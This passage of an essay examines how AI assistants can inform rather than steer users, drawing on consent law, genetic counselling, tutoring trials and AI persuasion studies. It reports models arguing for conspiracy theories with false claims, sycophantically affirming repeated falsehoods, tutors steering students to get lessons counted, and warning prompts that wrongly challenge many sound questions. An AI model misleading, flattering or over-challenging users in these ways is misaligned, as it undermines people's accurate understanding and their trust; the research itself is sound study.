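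The law allows a doctor to recommend the option they think best, but under the guidance that the judges quoted in *Montgomery*, the doctor "must not put pressure on the patient" to accept it. The obstetrician should have made sure that Montgomery knew the case for each option, then explained why she preferred a vaginal birth. An assistant can likewise pass on the NHS advice as a recommendation, give the reason for it, and leave the choice to the user.

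Genetic counsellors have tried hardest to avoid recommending anything. Their profession developed in the aftermath of eugenics, and its *non-directive* tradition holds that a counsellor shouldn't influence whether people have children or end a pregnancy. This is hard to achieve in practice. Susan Michie and colleagues analysed 131 consultations in 1997 and found an average of nearly six pieces of advice in each. The ideal still makes sense where the right choice depends almost entirely on a person's values. Whether to combine warfarin and ibuprofen depends much more on facts, so an assistant that refused to make a recommendation would be withholding useful advice.

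The form of a vaccine recommendation can matter a great deal. In a 2013 study, Douglas Opel and colleagues videotaped 111 conversations between American clinicians and parents. Most clinicians opened with a *presumptive* statement, such as "Well, we have to do some shots". The others used a *participatory* question, such as "What do you want to do about shots?" Parents were far more likely to resist after the question, but a 2015 analysis by Opel and colleagues found that they were also more likely to rate the visit highly.

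The study was small and observational, so clinicians may have chosen their opening to suit the parent. But if presumptive openings work, they do so partly by making it awkward to object, which raises a concern similar to the one in the dispute about nudges. An assistant could do something similar by quietly replacing ibuprofen with paracetamol on the user's packing list. If it tells the user about the swap and the reason for it, the user can easily undo it. Otherwise, the user may follow the list without learning about the danger, then buy ibuprofen for the next trip.

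*Motivational interviewing*, which William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed for problems such as heavy drinking, goes further. The counsellor asks questions that bring out a person's own reasons for change, then dwells on those more than on the reasons against. Its practitioners acknowledge that this is selective emphasis in favour of one outcome. It seems legitimate when a user has asked for help to stop smoking, because the goal is theirs. But Miller and Rollnick advise neutrality for decisions such as whether to donate a kidney. The warfarin user hasn't asked for help giving up ibuprofen, so the assistant doesn't have permission to use selective emphasis.

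Users differ in how much direction they want, and a developer could let them choose. *Which AI doctor would you like to see?* describes versions of GPT-4 that each follow one of four models of how doctors talk to patients. It also warns that persuasive models could have unintended effects. A user who picks a directive style has agreed to firmer recommendations, but not to having facts hidden or risks exaggerated.

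### Checking understanding and knowing when to stop

The judges in *Montgomery* described disclosure as a dialogue, and said that a doctor doesn't fulfil the duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information" or collecting a signature. Clinicians who check understanding often use *teach-back*, in which the patient explains the advice in their own words and the clinician corrects any mistakes. But such checks seem to be rare. In a 2003 study, Dean Schillinger and colleagues recorded doctors talking to patients with diabetes and found that the doctors checked recall or understanding for only 12% of new concepts. Patients whose doctors did check had better control of their blood sugar, though this may be because better doctors check more often.

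Asking the warfarin user to repeat the warning would be patronising, and most people would ignore the request. The assistant can partly check whether the user understood the warning by asking a useful question instead, such as whether a doctor has approved the ibuprofen. If the user answers, "No, but I'll skip the warfarin on days I take it," the assistant knows that the user has badly misunderstood and can correct the mistake at once.

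The assistant should return to the hike once the user says that a cardiologist has approved the ibuprofen, or that they understand the risk and would rather not discuss it. Repeating the warning would pressure them without telling them anything new. But if the user later mentions black stools, or says that three days have become three weeks, the assistant should raise the subject again because the risk has changed.

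### The warfarin warning in three versions

Each message below would appear above the hiking itinerary. Bold type marks the words that make the difference.

The vague version:

> **Some medicines can interact**, so please consult a healthcare professional if you have **any concerns**.

The informative version:

> **Taking ibuprofen with warfarin** makes serious bleeding more likely, and the NHS advises against it **unless a doctor has said it's OK**. In a Danish study of people on blood thinners, there were **about 35 bleeds per 1,000 people a year without painkillers like ibuprofen, and 63 with them**. A few days should add much less than a year would, but **I can't work out your own risk**. Paracetamol is usually safer, **though it may help your knee less**, and more than four 500 mg tablets a day for longer than a few days can also cause problems. Keep taking your warfarin as prescribed.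 Get medical help straight away if you have black, tarry stools or a nosebleed that won't stop. **Has a doctor or pharmacist approved the ibuprofen?**

The steering version:

> Painkillers like ibuprofen **more than double** the risk of bleeding for people on blood thinners, and **triple** the risk of **bleeding in the brain**. **People die of bleeds like these every year.** **Is a sore knee really worth that?**

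The vague message names neither drug. The user doesn't know about the danger, so they have no concerns, and the phrase "any concerns" implies that they don't need to act. The message protects the developer more than the user.

Every factual statement in the steering message is true. "More than double" is the Danish result for anti-inflammatory painkillers as a group, which had an adjusted rate 2.09 times as high. The figure for ibuprofen alone was 1.79, while naproxen, at 4.10, helped raise the group figure. "Triple" is also accurate, but the message leaves out how few people have a bleed in the brain. The closing question makes the user's pain seem trivial and disagreement embarrassing. The message also leaves out paracetamol and the possibility that a doctor might reasonably approve a short course.

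The informative message still favours one choice, because it includes advice against the combination. But it also gives the exception to that advice, a drawback of the alternative and the limits of the figures, which a user could use to decide differently. The message is well over 100 words, which is long for an unrequested warning. The assistant could open with the first sentence, the part about paracetamol and the final question, then offer the figures. It should keep the instructions to continue taking warfarin and watch for bleeding, because a user who misses them could come to harm.

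### Where the comparison with doctors fails

The doctor in the *McCulloch* example examines the patient, runs tests and talks to them before cutting ten treatments to four. An assistant has a few typed sentences to go on. It can't see a swollen knee or check how quickly the user's blood clots, and it may not know about an old ulcer or a kidney problem. The user might have stopped taking warfarin last month, or be asking for their father. The assistant can ask, but it can't verify the answers, and some medical questions rest on a mistaken assumption the user never thinks to mention.

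This most weakens the second half of the materiality test, which covers what matters to the particular patient. A doctor should often know that, but an assistant usually has to guess, and a guess based on a stereotype could lead it to withhold something important. The assistant should therefore rely mainly on what a reasonable person in the user's position would want to know, and adjust for what this user has said.

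Doctors also owe their patients a legal duty of care. A patient can sue, and a regulator can stop a doctor from practising. It is much less clear what a developer owes to someone who mentioned a painkiller while planning a hike. A surgeon also can't operate without the patient's consent, whereas the user can take ibuprofen without the assistant's agreement. Consent law is a good standard for what a designer should include in a warning, but it doesn't provide anyone to enforce that standard.

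The natural response to this ignorance is to refer the user to a professional. A referral helps if it is specific, such as a suggestion to ask a pharmacist whether three days of ibuprofen is safe with the user's warfarin dose. It does little for people who can't afford a doctor or get to a pharmacy. *Solidarity or Segregation?*, which examines OpenAI's ChatGPT Health, warns that warm, humanlike answers could falsely reassure such people that a chatbot can replace a trained professional. For them, the most useful lines in the warning may be those that describe the symptoms of a bleed and tell them to get emergency help.

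## Teaching a user, with tutoring research as the guide

Every question and demonstration in a physics lesson on falling bodies is meant to lead the student to the correct law. The teacher can't leave that conclusion to the student the way a doctor who has explained the risks can leave a decision to the patient. Anyone who writes a rule against steering therefore has to explain why it is acceptable to lead a student this way.

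### When a teacher may aim at a belief

Philosophers of education usually approach this by asking what turns teaching into indoctrination. In *Indoctrination*, Ranalli (2022) sorts their answers into theories about what someone teaches, how they teach it and what state of mind results. All three face counterexamples. If indoctrination means teaching an ideology as correct, then a civics class that explains why democracy is just would count. If it means getting students to believe something they can't rationally evaluate, it leaves out the many indoctrinators who teach standard arguments for their faith and rebuttals to its critics. If it means producing dogmatism, it includes a child who learns that the Earth is round and never gives flat-Earthers a hearing, though it's hard to see that anyone has wronged her.

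In *Closed-minded Belief and Indoctrination* (2022), Ranalli defends a more specific account, on which indoctrination works through content that includes a warning against seriously considering the alternatives, as if doing so were wicked or irrational. The content can be true. If a tutor told the physics student that only an idiot would question Galileo, it would be indoctrinating her even though Galileo was right.

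These theories suggest that a target belief is legitimate when the learner has asked to learn the subject, the evidence for the belief is strong, the teacher supplies the reasons, and the learner can test the claim and reject it. No single condition is enough. Some people join cults voluntarily, so a request to learn doesn't justify everything the teacher then does. Supplying reasons isn't enough either, because a good preacher can offer plenty of them. Strong evidence doesn't help a student who has only learned to repeat the conclusion.

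The physics student meets these conditions fairly well. She asked only for help with her homework, but she can't do it properly without replacing her beliefs about gravity. She can also check the answer in her own kitchen, while most people can't check what they learn from an assistant so easily.

### Which questions a tutor may treat as settled

In 2008, Michael Hand proposed the *epistemic criterion*, a test for when the evidence is strong enough to teach a claim as true. According to Tillson's summary in *When to teach for belief* (2017), a teacher should teach a claim as true if it is known to be true and the lesson is about whether it is. If nobody knows whether a plausible claim is true, the teacher should help pupils understand it without trying to persuade them either way. Hand calls teaching that aims at belief *directive*, and allows it only by rational means, such as presenting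 all the relevant evidence with sound arguments or relying on the teacher's recognised expertise.

By this test, an assistant may teach that the Moon landings happened and that weight alone doesn't make things fall faster, but not that taxes are too high.

Hand gives two reasons for the criterion. If a teacher stays neutral on a question with decisive evidence, pupils get the idea that evidence doesn't settle anything. Getting pupils to believe something the evidence leaves open is indoctrination, because the teacher must have used non-rational means to do it.

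Critics have attacked both halves. Warnick and Smith point out that a maths teacher who sets a problem without giving the answer doesn't lead pupils to think there is none, because they understand that she wants them to find it. Tillson adds that people can reasonably believe something on evidence that doesn't compel everyone, so a teacher could persuade them of it without trickery. Hand surveyed the objections again in *Revisited* (2025) and still defends the criterion.

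Tillson would keep it for what he calls *momentous* propositions, where being wrong or uninformed does real damage. His example is a heavy smoker with lung cancer whose doctor had never mentioned the link because the patient had never asked. The warfarin user's situation fits this description. A mistake about falling objects matters less, but Tillson also counts beliefs as momentous if they support a lot of later learning, and a student who gets gravity wrong will struggle with most of mechanics.

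Tillson has another objection, which matters more for AI. Hand separates directive from non-directive teaching by the teacher's intention, so two teachers could behave identically and only one would be at fault. Tillson wants to look at conduct, including what he calls "micro-directivity", such as nodding at one pupil's answer and raising an eyebrow at another's. An assistant can do this by praising a user's reasoning whenever it moves towards one view of taxation and saying nothing about the rest. A grader can count these instances in a transcript without knowing the intent behind them.

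Warnick and Smith prefer a "soft-directive" style, in which the teacher says which position seems most reasonable, gives the reasons, and asks pupils to think about why it might be wrong. This suits an assistant well on settled questions, but on open ones it still pushes a great many users toward the developer's view.

Someone also has to decide what counts as known. *The Limits of Indoctrination Talk* (Blog of the APA, 2026) says that whoever has the power to decide, usually a school, a district or state officials, settles disputes over school indoctrination. For an assistant, the developer has that power. Standley (2025), in *On the Special Epistemic Obligations of the Educator*, argues that educators have a greater obligation than laypeople to take care over what they believe. A company that teaches millions of people should reasonably be held to at least the same standard as educators.

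### Choosing examples

Much of a teacher's influence comes from the examples she picks. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014) model this mathematically in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*. In their model, the teacher knows the correct hypothesis h and picks a piece of data d with probability proportional to how strongly a learner would believe h after seeing d. The learner knows that the teacher chooses this way and takes this into account.

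Suppose a student is considering three ideas about falling objects: that heavier things fall faster, that things fall at the same rate unless air slows them, and that everything always falls at the same rate. The second is correct. At first she thinks all three are equally likely, and the tutor can show her one of three demonstrations.

| Demonstration | Ideas that fit the result | Her belief in the correct idea afterwards |
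|---|---|---|
| In air, a hammer lands before a feather | Heavier is faster; air slows things | 50% |
| In a vacuum, a hammer and a feather land together | Air slows things; everything falls alike | 50% |
| In air, a crumpled sheet of paper lands before an identical flat one | Air slows things | 100% |

The model's teacher shows the paper with probability 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 50%, and each of the other two examples with probability 25%. A teacher who always picked the most helpful example would show the paper every time.

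But suppose the real student is already 80% sure that heavier things fall faster, and gives 15% to the correct idea and 5% to the last one. Dropping the hammer and feather in air only raises her belief in the correct idea to 0.15 ÷ 0.95, or about 16%, so that demonstration is nearly useless. Dropping them in a vacuum raises it to 0.15 ÷ 0.20 = 75%. A tutor can't choose the demonstration well without first finding out what she thinks.

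People teach roughly as the model predicts. Shafto and colleagues had undergraduates teach someone the position of a hidden rectangle by marking points inside or outside it. When they marked points inside, they strongly favoured the corners. Learners who believed a teacher had chosen the points drew rectangles with those points near the corners, while learners who had picked the points themselves did not.

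The same formula works for a false target. If a tutor wanted the student to keep believing that heavier things fall faster, it would show her the hammer and feather, then a brick and a leaf, then a bowling ball and a balloon. Every demonstration would be genuine. The tutor is steering when it picks examples because they fit the target and leaves out the ones that could count against it.

Learners who trust a teacher are more exposed to this, because they also draw conclusions from what she leaves out. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011), in *The double-edged sword of pedagogy*, gave 85 preschoolers a toy that could squeak, light up, play notes and show a reversed reflection. When an adult said she would show them how the toy worked and demonstrated only the squeak, children found an average of 0.72 functions out of the other three. When she interrupted the same demonstration to say she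 had to write something down, they found 1.3.

The interrupted demonstration suggests that a tutor can take an easy precaution by mentioning that there is more to the subject than it has covered, although preschoolers with a toy are quite different from a teenager with a physics problem.

### Naming the mistake, giving hints and simplifying

A *refutation text* states a common misconception, says it is wrong and explains the correct idea. For the student it might read: "Many people think heavier objects fall faster, because hammers beat feathers. Weight isn't the reason. Air slows the feather much more than the hammer." Researchers who pooled 76 studies found that such texts consistently worked better than explanations that never mention the mistake. In one experiment the advantage was still there two weeks later, and readers who found the text more surprising tended to revise their beliefs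 more.

The method works only if the learner actually makes the mistake being refuted. If a tutor refutes a sillier version of her view, it leaves her actual view unaddressed. The method is also easy to misuse on open questions, because "many people think taxes discourage work, but this is wrong" sounds as authoritative as the passage about feathers.

Telling a student the answer gets her moving again, but she may stop thinking. If the tutor makes her work for it, she may think harder or give up. Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven call this the *assistance dilemma*. On LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma* page, they argue that neither side of the debate over direct instruction will prove right in general, because the best amount of help depends on the goal and on what the student already knows. Many tutoring programs start with a vague hint and get more specific each time the student asks, but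 students often click through the hints until the answer appears.

An AI tutor can hold back an answer without steering the learner if doing so serves the learner's own aim of learning. It becomes steering when the developer earns more from longer lessons and the tutor has learned to add another hint. Transcripts of the two cases could look much alike, so it matters what training rewarded.

Simplifications are harder to judge because they are false. "All objects fall at the same rate" is wrong on any planet with an atmosphere. If a golf ball and a table-tennis ball are dropped from 10 metres, the golf ball should land about 0.3 seconds earlier, according to a standard drag calculation. The balls are almost the same size, so the difference comes from their weight. The philosopher Catherine Elgin calls useful idealisations like this "felicitous falsehoods", and argues that they help people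 understand by making one feature of the world stand out.

A simplification seems acceptable if it gives the right answer to the problem at hand, if the learner could find out where it fails, and if the tutor would say so when asked. These conditions rule out using a simplification to win an argument. If the student brings up the table-tennis ball and the tutor still insists that everything falls at the same rate, the tutor is defending a false claim against good evidence because it is on the syllabus.

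### What the trials of AI tutors measured

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) describe a trial in maths classes at a Turkish high school. Nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes took part, with four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, another with a version that drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers, and a third with only their books and notes.

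KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that pupils with the plain chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than the third group, then scored 17% worse on a test taken without it. Pupils with the hint-giving version solved 127% more practice problems and did no better or worse on the test. The guardrails prevented the damage but produced no measurable learning, and a developer who looked only at practice scores would have thought the tool was a great success.

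AI tutoring had better results in university physics. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Greg Kestin and colleagues taught 194 Harvard students one lesson with an AI tutor and another in a class where students work on problems together before the lecturer explains. According to KQED, the tutor was instructed to get students to try a problem before it revealed the answer. In a conference abstract, Miller and Kestin reported gains of close to a standard deviation from AI-supported lessons, which would move an average student above about five-sixths of the comparison group. But students took the tests right after each lesson, so the results don't show how much of the learning lasted.

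Google's LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi used several tests of increasing difficulty in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025). The trial involved 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British schools. Pupils who got a question wrong received a written hint, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat with LearnLM in which a person checked every message.

| Later success | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a human checking |
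|---|---|---|---|
| Same question again | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| At least one later question on the topic | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The top row shows very little about understanding. A pupil who has just discussed why her answer was wrong can often work out which option the tutor had in mind and comply by choosing it. The bottom row is more informative because no one had coached her on that question. LearnLM's lead over human tutors there was 5.5 points, with a plausible range from −1.4 to 12.4, so there may be no real difference. The human checkers approved 76.4% of LearnLM's messages with at most a character or two changed, but they rewrote others heavily, so the result reflects the work of both LearnLM and the checkers.

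In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. Some were allowed to use AI, and about 70% of those did. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, the group with access scored 0.28 standard deviations higher than the group without, and a week later it still scored 0.21 higher.

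How students used the AI seemed to matter. Those who had it write for them handed in much better essays than the control group, but had lost that advantage a week later when they wrote unaided. Those who used it to explain things kept most of their gain on the test. Only 9% of the AI users, probably fewer than ten people, used it purely to write for them, and students chose how to use it. But Contractor and Reyes also looked at six experiments that randomly pushed learners towards using AI as a tutor, and scores on later tests rose in four of them.

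The newest trials are larger or more direct. In *StudentBench* (2026), students preparing for the GRE, a US graduate admissions exam, had an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or neither. AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains, which the researchers defined as within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other. The second test used new questions but came straight after the session. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covered 7,200 students over three semesters and found better results in supervised, in-person exams when instructors designed their own AI tools. This is probably the best evidence so far that the benefits can last through a real course, but the trial tested the policy of letting instructors choose and doesn't show which of their methods worked.

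So far this section has only covered getting answers right. Around 1990 the Harvard physicist Eric Mazur tested his students on basic ideas about force, and one student asked whether to answer according to what he had taught or how she really thought about such things. She could have passed his exam without believing anything he had taught about force. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) makes the related point that the AI trials assigned students to different tools but at most partly observed how much of the thinking the students did themselves.

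To find out whether a tutor informs students, a developer needs both delayed tests and transfer tests. Delayed tests show which students remembered an answer just long enough to give it. Transfer tests use problems that look different from the ones in the lesson, to show whether students learned more than a slogan. Preferably, the tests include questions on which the slogan gives the wrong answer.

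### The falling-objects lesson

Suppose a student has to work out for homework whether a 1 kg ball or a 5 kg ball of the same size lands first when dropped from 2 metres, and how long the fall takes. The student picks the 5 kg ball, reasoning that heavier things fall faster.

The assistant's first message should ask why she thinks so and offer her either an explanation now or a two-minute experiment. She mentions hammers and feathers, and picks the experiment. The assistant now knows that her belief comes from something she has seen, and that another example with a feather won't help.

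In its second message, a poor tutor asks a student, "Since gravity accelerates everything equally, which ball do you think lands first?" The question gives away the answer, so when she says "together", the tutor can't tell whether she understands. If the developer counts a lesson as complete once the student agrees, the tutor has a strong incentive to ask questions like this, and it is steering her towards agreement to get the lesson counted.

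In a better second message, the tutor asks her to make a prediction and test it. She fills one plastic bottle with water, half-fills an identical one, and writes down which will land first and by how much. Then she drops them together from shoulder height onto grass. The tutor expects a particular result, but its expectation doesn't affect how the bottles fall, and her written prediction makes it hard for either of them to pretend afterwards that she predicted something else.

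How the tutor responds to the student's report matters more than the task itself. Tillson remarks that when a school experiment goes wrong, the teacher says the class did it badly, never that they have made a discovery. If the student says the full bottle landed first, the assistant should ask whether she let go of both at once and suggest filming it. If the film also shows the full bottle landing first, the assistant should take that result seriously and discuss air resistance, even though this complicates the lesson.

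If she hears a single thud, she has a surprising fact and no reason for it, so in the third message the tutor asks Galileo's question about a light stone tied to a heavy one. She may well object that two stones on a string are still two stones. That is a reasonable objection, and a tutor that brushes it aside has stopped giving reasons. It could ask her to imagine the string getting shorter until the stones touch, then someone gluing them together, and to say at what point the pair would suddenly speed up. If she still isn't convinced, she can drop the bottles again.

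In its fourth message, the assistant returns to her feather, because otherwise she will use the new rule for homework and keep her old one for everyday life. She drops a flat sheet of paper and a crumpled one of the same weight, and the crumpled one lands well before the flat one. The assistant can now tell her directly that hammers fall faster than feathers because of air resistance, and that the effect is too small to matter for two heavy balls falling 2 metres. The balls land together, as nearly as anyone could tell, after √(2 × 2 ÷ 9.8) ≈ 0.64 seconds, which completes her homework.

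The assistant could check whether she understood by asking, ideally a few days later, about two skydivers with identical parachutes, one of them much heavier. A student who has only memorized that weight makes no difference will say they land together. One who understood will say the heavier skydiver lands first, because the same parachute slows a heavier person less. That answer may sound like her old belief, and a careless grader would mark it wrong.

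### People who never enrolled

Most users of an assistant aren't there to be taught. Someone who asks how long a spanner dropped from a 20-metre scaffold takes to reach the ground wants a number (about two seconds), and would be irritated if the assistant asked what they thought would happen. Steven Byrnes's point that nobody can explain well without caring whether the listener understands is true of teaching, but not every question calls for a lesson.

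In the LearnLM trial with real pupils, 44.3% of the human tutors' edits were to the pacing, usually because the model kept asking questions after the pupil had had enough. One tutor described LearnLM asking more about a correct answer when the child, who knew what she was doing, asked if she could go.

An assistant that withholds an answer so that someone will learn is deciding how they should spend their evening. Parents and the state have given schools the authority to make that decision, but an assistant has no such authority over an adult. The student in the falling-balls example may also have a history essay due tomorrow. Letting the user choose, as OpenAI's current Spec does, is fair only if the assistant is honest about what they lose by taking the quick answer.

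Users tend to misjudge what they lose. Contractor and Reyes asked the students who had worked without AI how much AI would have raised their scores on the test a week later. The students guessed 25.5 percentage points on average, but the measured effect was 3.9. An assistant can tell the student in one sentence that people who have AI do the work often can't do it alone afterwards. If she still wants the answer, the assistant should tell her it's 0.64 seconds and let her get on with the essay.

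## Correcting a user who is mistaken

A user asks for ten questions for a pub quiz about the 1960s. He mentions in passing that NASA faked the Moon landings, since the flag waves in the film and there's no wind on the Moon. He didn't ask about the landings, and his mistake won't physically harm him. The assistant has to decide whether to say anything about it, and how much.

Many psychologists doubted that evidence could change people's belief in conspiracies, because they thought such beliefs meet a need, such as a wish for control. If that were right, an assistant could justifiably leave these errors uncorrected.

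### Whether an assistant can correct a belief

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, give their reasons, and rate their belief from 0 to 100. GPT-4 Turbo received these answers and an instruction to "very effectively persuade" the person that the theory was wrong. The person and the model then exchanged three rounds of messages, which took about eight minutes. A control group talked to the model about something else.

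Among people who discussed their theory with the model, belief in it fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. In the first experiment, 27.4% of them ended up below the midpoint of the belief scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. Their average belief had not risen again two months later. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims as true and none as false.

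Sina's *Science发文关切，数据出错但结论没变* (2026) reported in June that the journal *Science* had attached an expression of concern to the paper over problems with its data. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* describes inconsistent screening of participants and stray rows in the public data file. Costello and his co-authors posted corrected files in September 2026 as *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The main analyses now cover 2,044 believers and still show a reduction in belief of about 20% that lasts two months.

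Later experiments tested what made the dialogues effective. *Just the facts* compared eight versions of the dialogue with 1,297 people, and the effect persisted despite most of the changes. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, summarise this research as showing that relevant facts and evidence were the key. Who presents them seems to matter less, since *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that the method also works when people think they are talking to a human.

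Appeals to people's values may add little. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 US election. Dialogues tailored to their values did not differ significantly in effect from dialogues that tailored only the information, and both worked better than simply saying the claim was wrong. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues extended the method to long-standing prejudices in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*.

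*Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025) reports that 29% of participants moved from an inaccurate belief to a more accurate one after talking with GPT-4o for about five minutes. But the conversations did not reduce Republicans' certainty in false beliefs about the causes of climate change or the safety of COVID-19 vaccines.

The participants had also all agreed to take part in a study and discuss their belief, which the man with the quiz has not. The model in the 2024 trial gave accurate information, but it was instructed to lower participants' ratings of their belief, not to help them judge better.

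That difference matters more when few facts are known. Costello, Rabb and colleagues ran the same kind of dialogue days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The dialogues lowered people's belief in their own theories by about 7 points compared with an unrelated chat, and by about 6 compared with reading a list of the known facts. But almost nothing was publicly known about the man who shot at Trump, so it is hard to say how much suspicion would have been reasonable. The model's replies also sometimes included the argument that such theories disrespect the victims, which may be a good reason not to spread a theory but isn't evidence that it is false.

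### The same method in reverse

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) studied 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. The researchers told an AI model to argue either for or against the theory, and in most versions of the experiment they allowed it to lie. About nine in ten of the theories were false, according to fact-checks.

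| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

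Truth had some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of people changed their belief by 40 points or more when the model argued against a conspiracy theory, but only 7% did when it argued in favour. People who received a correction straight after the misleading conversation ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. GPT-5.2 mostly did not follow the instruction to promote conspiracies, and belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince.

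The third row is the most useful for a designer. Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims reduced its ability to mislead people by almost two-thirds and barely affected its ability to correct them. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model wouldn't argue for the theory, or started to but ended up arguing against it. Even with the instruction, the model still raised belief in mostly false theories through selective emphasis.

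### Why a pile of facts doesn't show informing

Facts and evidence are also effective in political persuasion. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Of eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to people's moral values, supplying facts and evidence was the most effective. It moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average.

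Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, but the most persuasive settings were also less accurate. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies.

They also trained a second model to predict which of at least twelve draft replies would change someone's mind most, and sent that one. This automates what the developer does by testing forty ibuprofen warnings and keeping the most effective. On open models, the method increased persuasion by 2.3 points, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 points.

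Combining the most persuasive settings gave an estimated effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for an average setting. The number of claims per conversation rose from 5.6 to 22.5, and the share that were inaccurate rose from 16% to 30%. The number of inaccurate claims per conversation therefore rose from about one to nearly seven.

The falsehoods may not have been what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it became no more convincing. The errors seem more like a by-product of making many claims quickly. This is mildly reassuring about lying, but it also means that an honest persuader can be almost as convincing using only true facts that favour its side.

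The way an assistant words a claim also affects how far people move towards its position. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tested this by showing 304 people AI answers with either one fact and one source or several of each. Some answers were hedged, some stated the claim plainly, and some added phrases such as "undoubtedly". Answers with more facts and sources moved people further towards the AI's position. Plain statements moved them 15.6 points on average, compared with 13.2 for emphatic ones and 10.6 for hedged ones.

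On factual questions, the AI was always right, and the share of people with the correct answer rose from 63% to 80%. On matters of opinion, it argued for and against each person's view equally often, and agreement with the AI rose from 50% to 65%. People moved towards the AI's position almost as much on matters of opinion, where there was no correct answer, as on factual questions.

A developer can't conclude that an assistant is informing people just because it makes many accurate, well-sourced claims. The assistant may have left out facts that it would have mentioned if they had helped its case.

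### Models that go along with the mistake

An assistant can also fail a sceptical user by agreeing with them. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a test in which researchers repeated a false statement to seven models throughout a conversation. Depending on the model, between 0.08% and 12.3% of responses affirmed the statement. Some models switched between accepting and rejecting the same claim.

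Even a 12.3% rate matters, because a persistent user needs the model to give in only once. If each reply were independent, which is a simplification, the worst model would have a 73% chance of giving in at least once over ten attempts, and the best model less than a 1% chance.

Models also move toward a user's view when instructed to disagree. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to argue against people's views on 50 controversial topics. People's opinions moved by 0.87 points on a five-point scale, barely more than the 0.75 in a group that read a fixed statement. The model's stated position moved by 1.19 points, and by 1.48 when it had personal information about the user. Some of this movement may have been reasonable, since a good debater also concedes points. But people's personal stories were among the things most likely to trigger a change, and a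 personal story is rarely strong evidence about a policy.

Training on user ratings probably makes the problem worse, because it can reward a model for misleading people. In the first of the conspiracy-promotion experiments, people rated the model that argued for their half-believed theory as more informative and collaborative than the one that argued against it. Their trust in AI also rose more when the model argued for the theory.

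A medical question can rest on a false assumption. Someone might ask how to tell their family that a cancer is untreatable when it can be treated. An answer could give kind and accurate advice about talking to family and still leave out the most important fact, that the cancer is treatable. In 2025 Wang Bill Zhu and colleagues published Cancer-Myth, a set of 585 cancer questions with false assumptions, which they designed to make models fail. None of the models in their first tests, including GPT-4o, corrected more than 30% of the assumptions. In a later round that included GPT-5, the best result was 43%.

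Zhu and colleagues then tried prompts that warned models to look for false assumptions. The best of these raised the correction rate to 80%, but the model also objected to 41% of questions that contained no false assumption. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 questions contain a false assumption. The model would catch 40 of them and wrongly challenge about 390 of the other 950. Ordinary questions are probably easier than the ones in the test, so the real number of wrong challenges may be much lower. Still, constant corrections would have the same problem as constant drug alerts.

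### Whether the question is settled

Hand's criterion for teachers also applies to correcting users. By that criterion, it is settled that the Moon landings happened, but if a user asks about a gunman's motives three days after a shooting, the accurate answer is that nobody knows yet.

Many political disagreements involve both facts and values. Goel contrasts the claim that immigrants commit more crimes than US citizens, which evidence can address, with the view that there is too much immigration to the United States. The second may rest on ideas about fairness or national identity. An assistant that corrects the crime claim shouldn't act as though it has also settled whether there is too much immigration.

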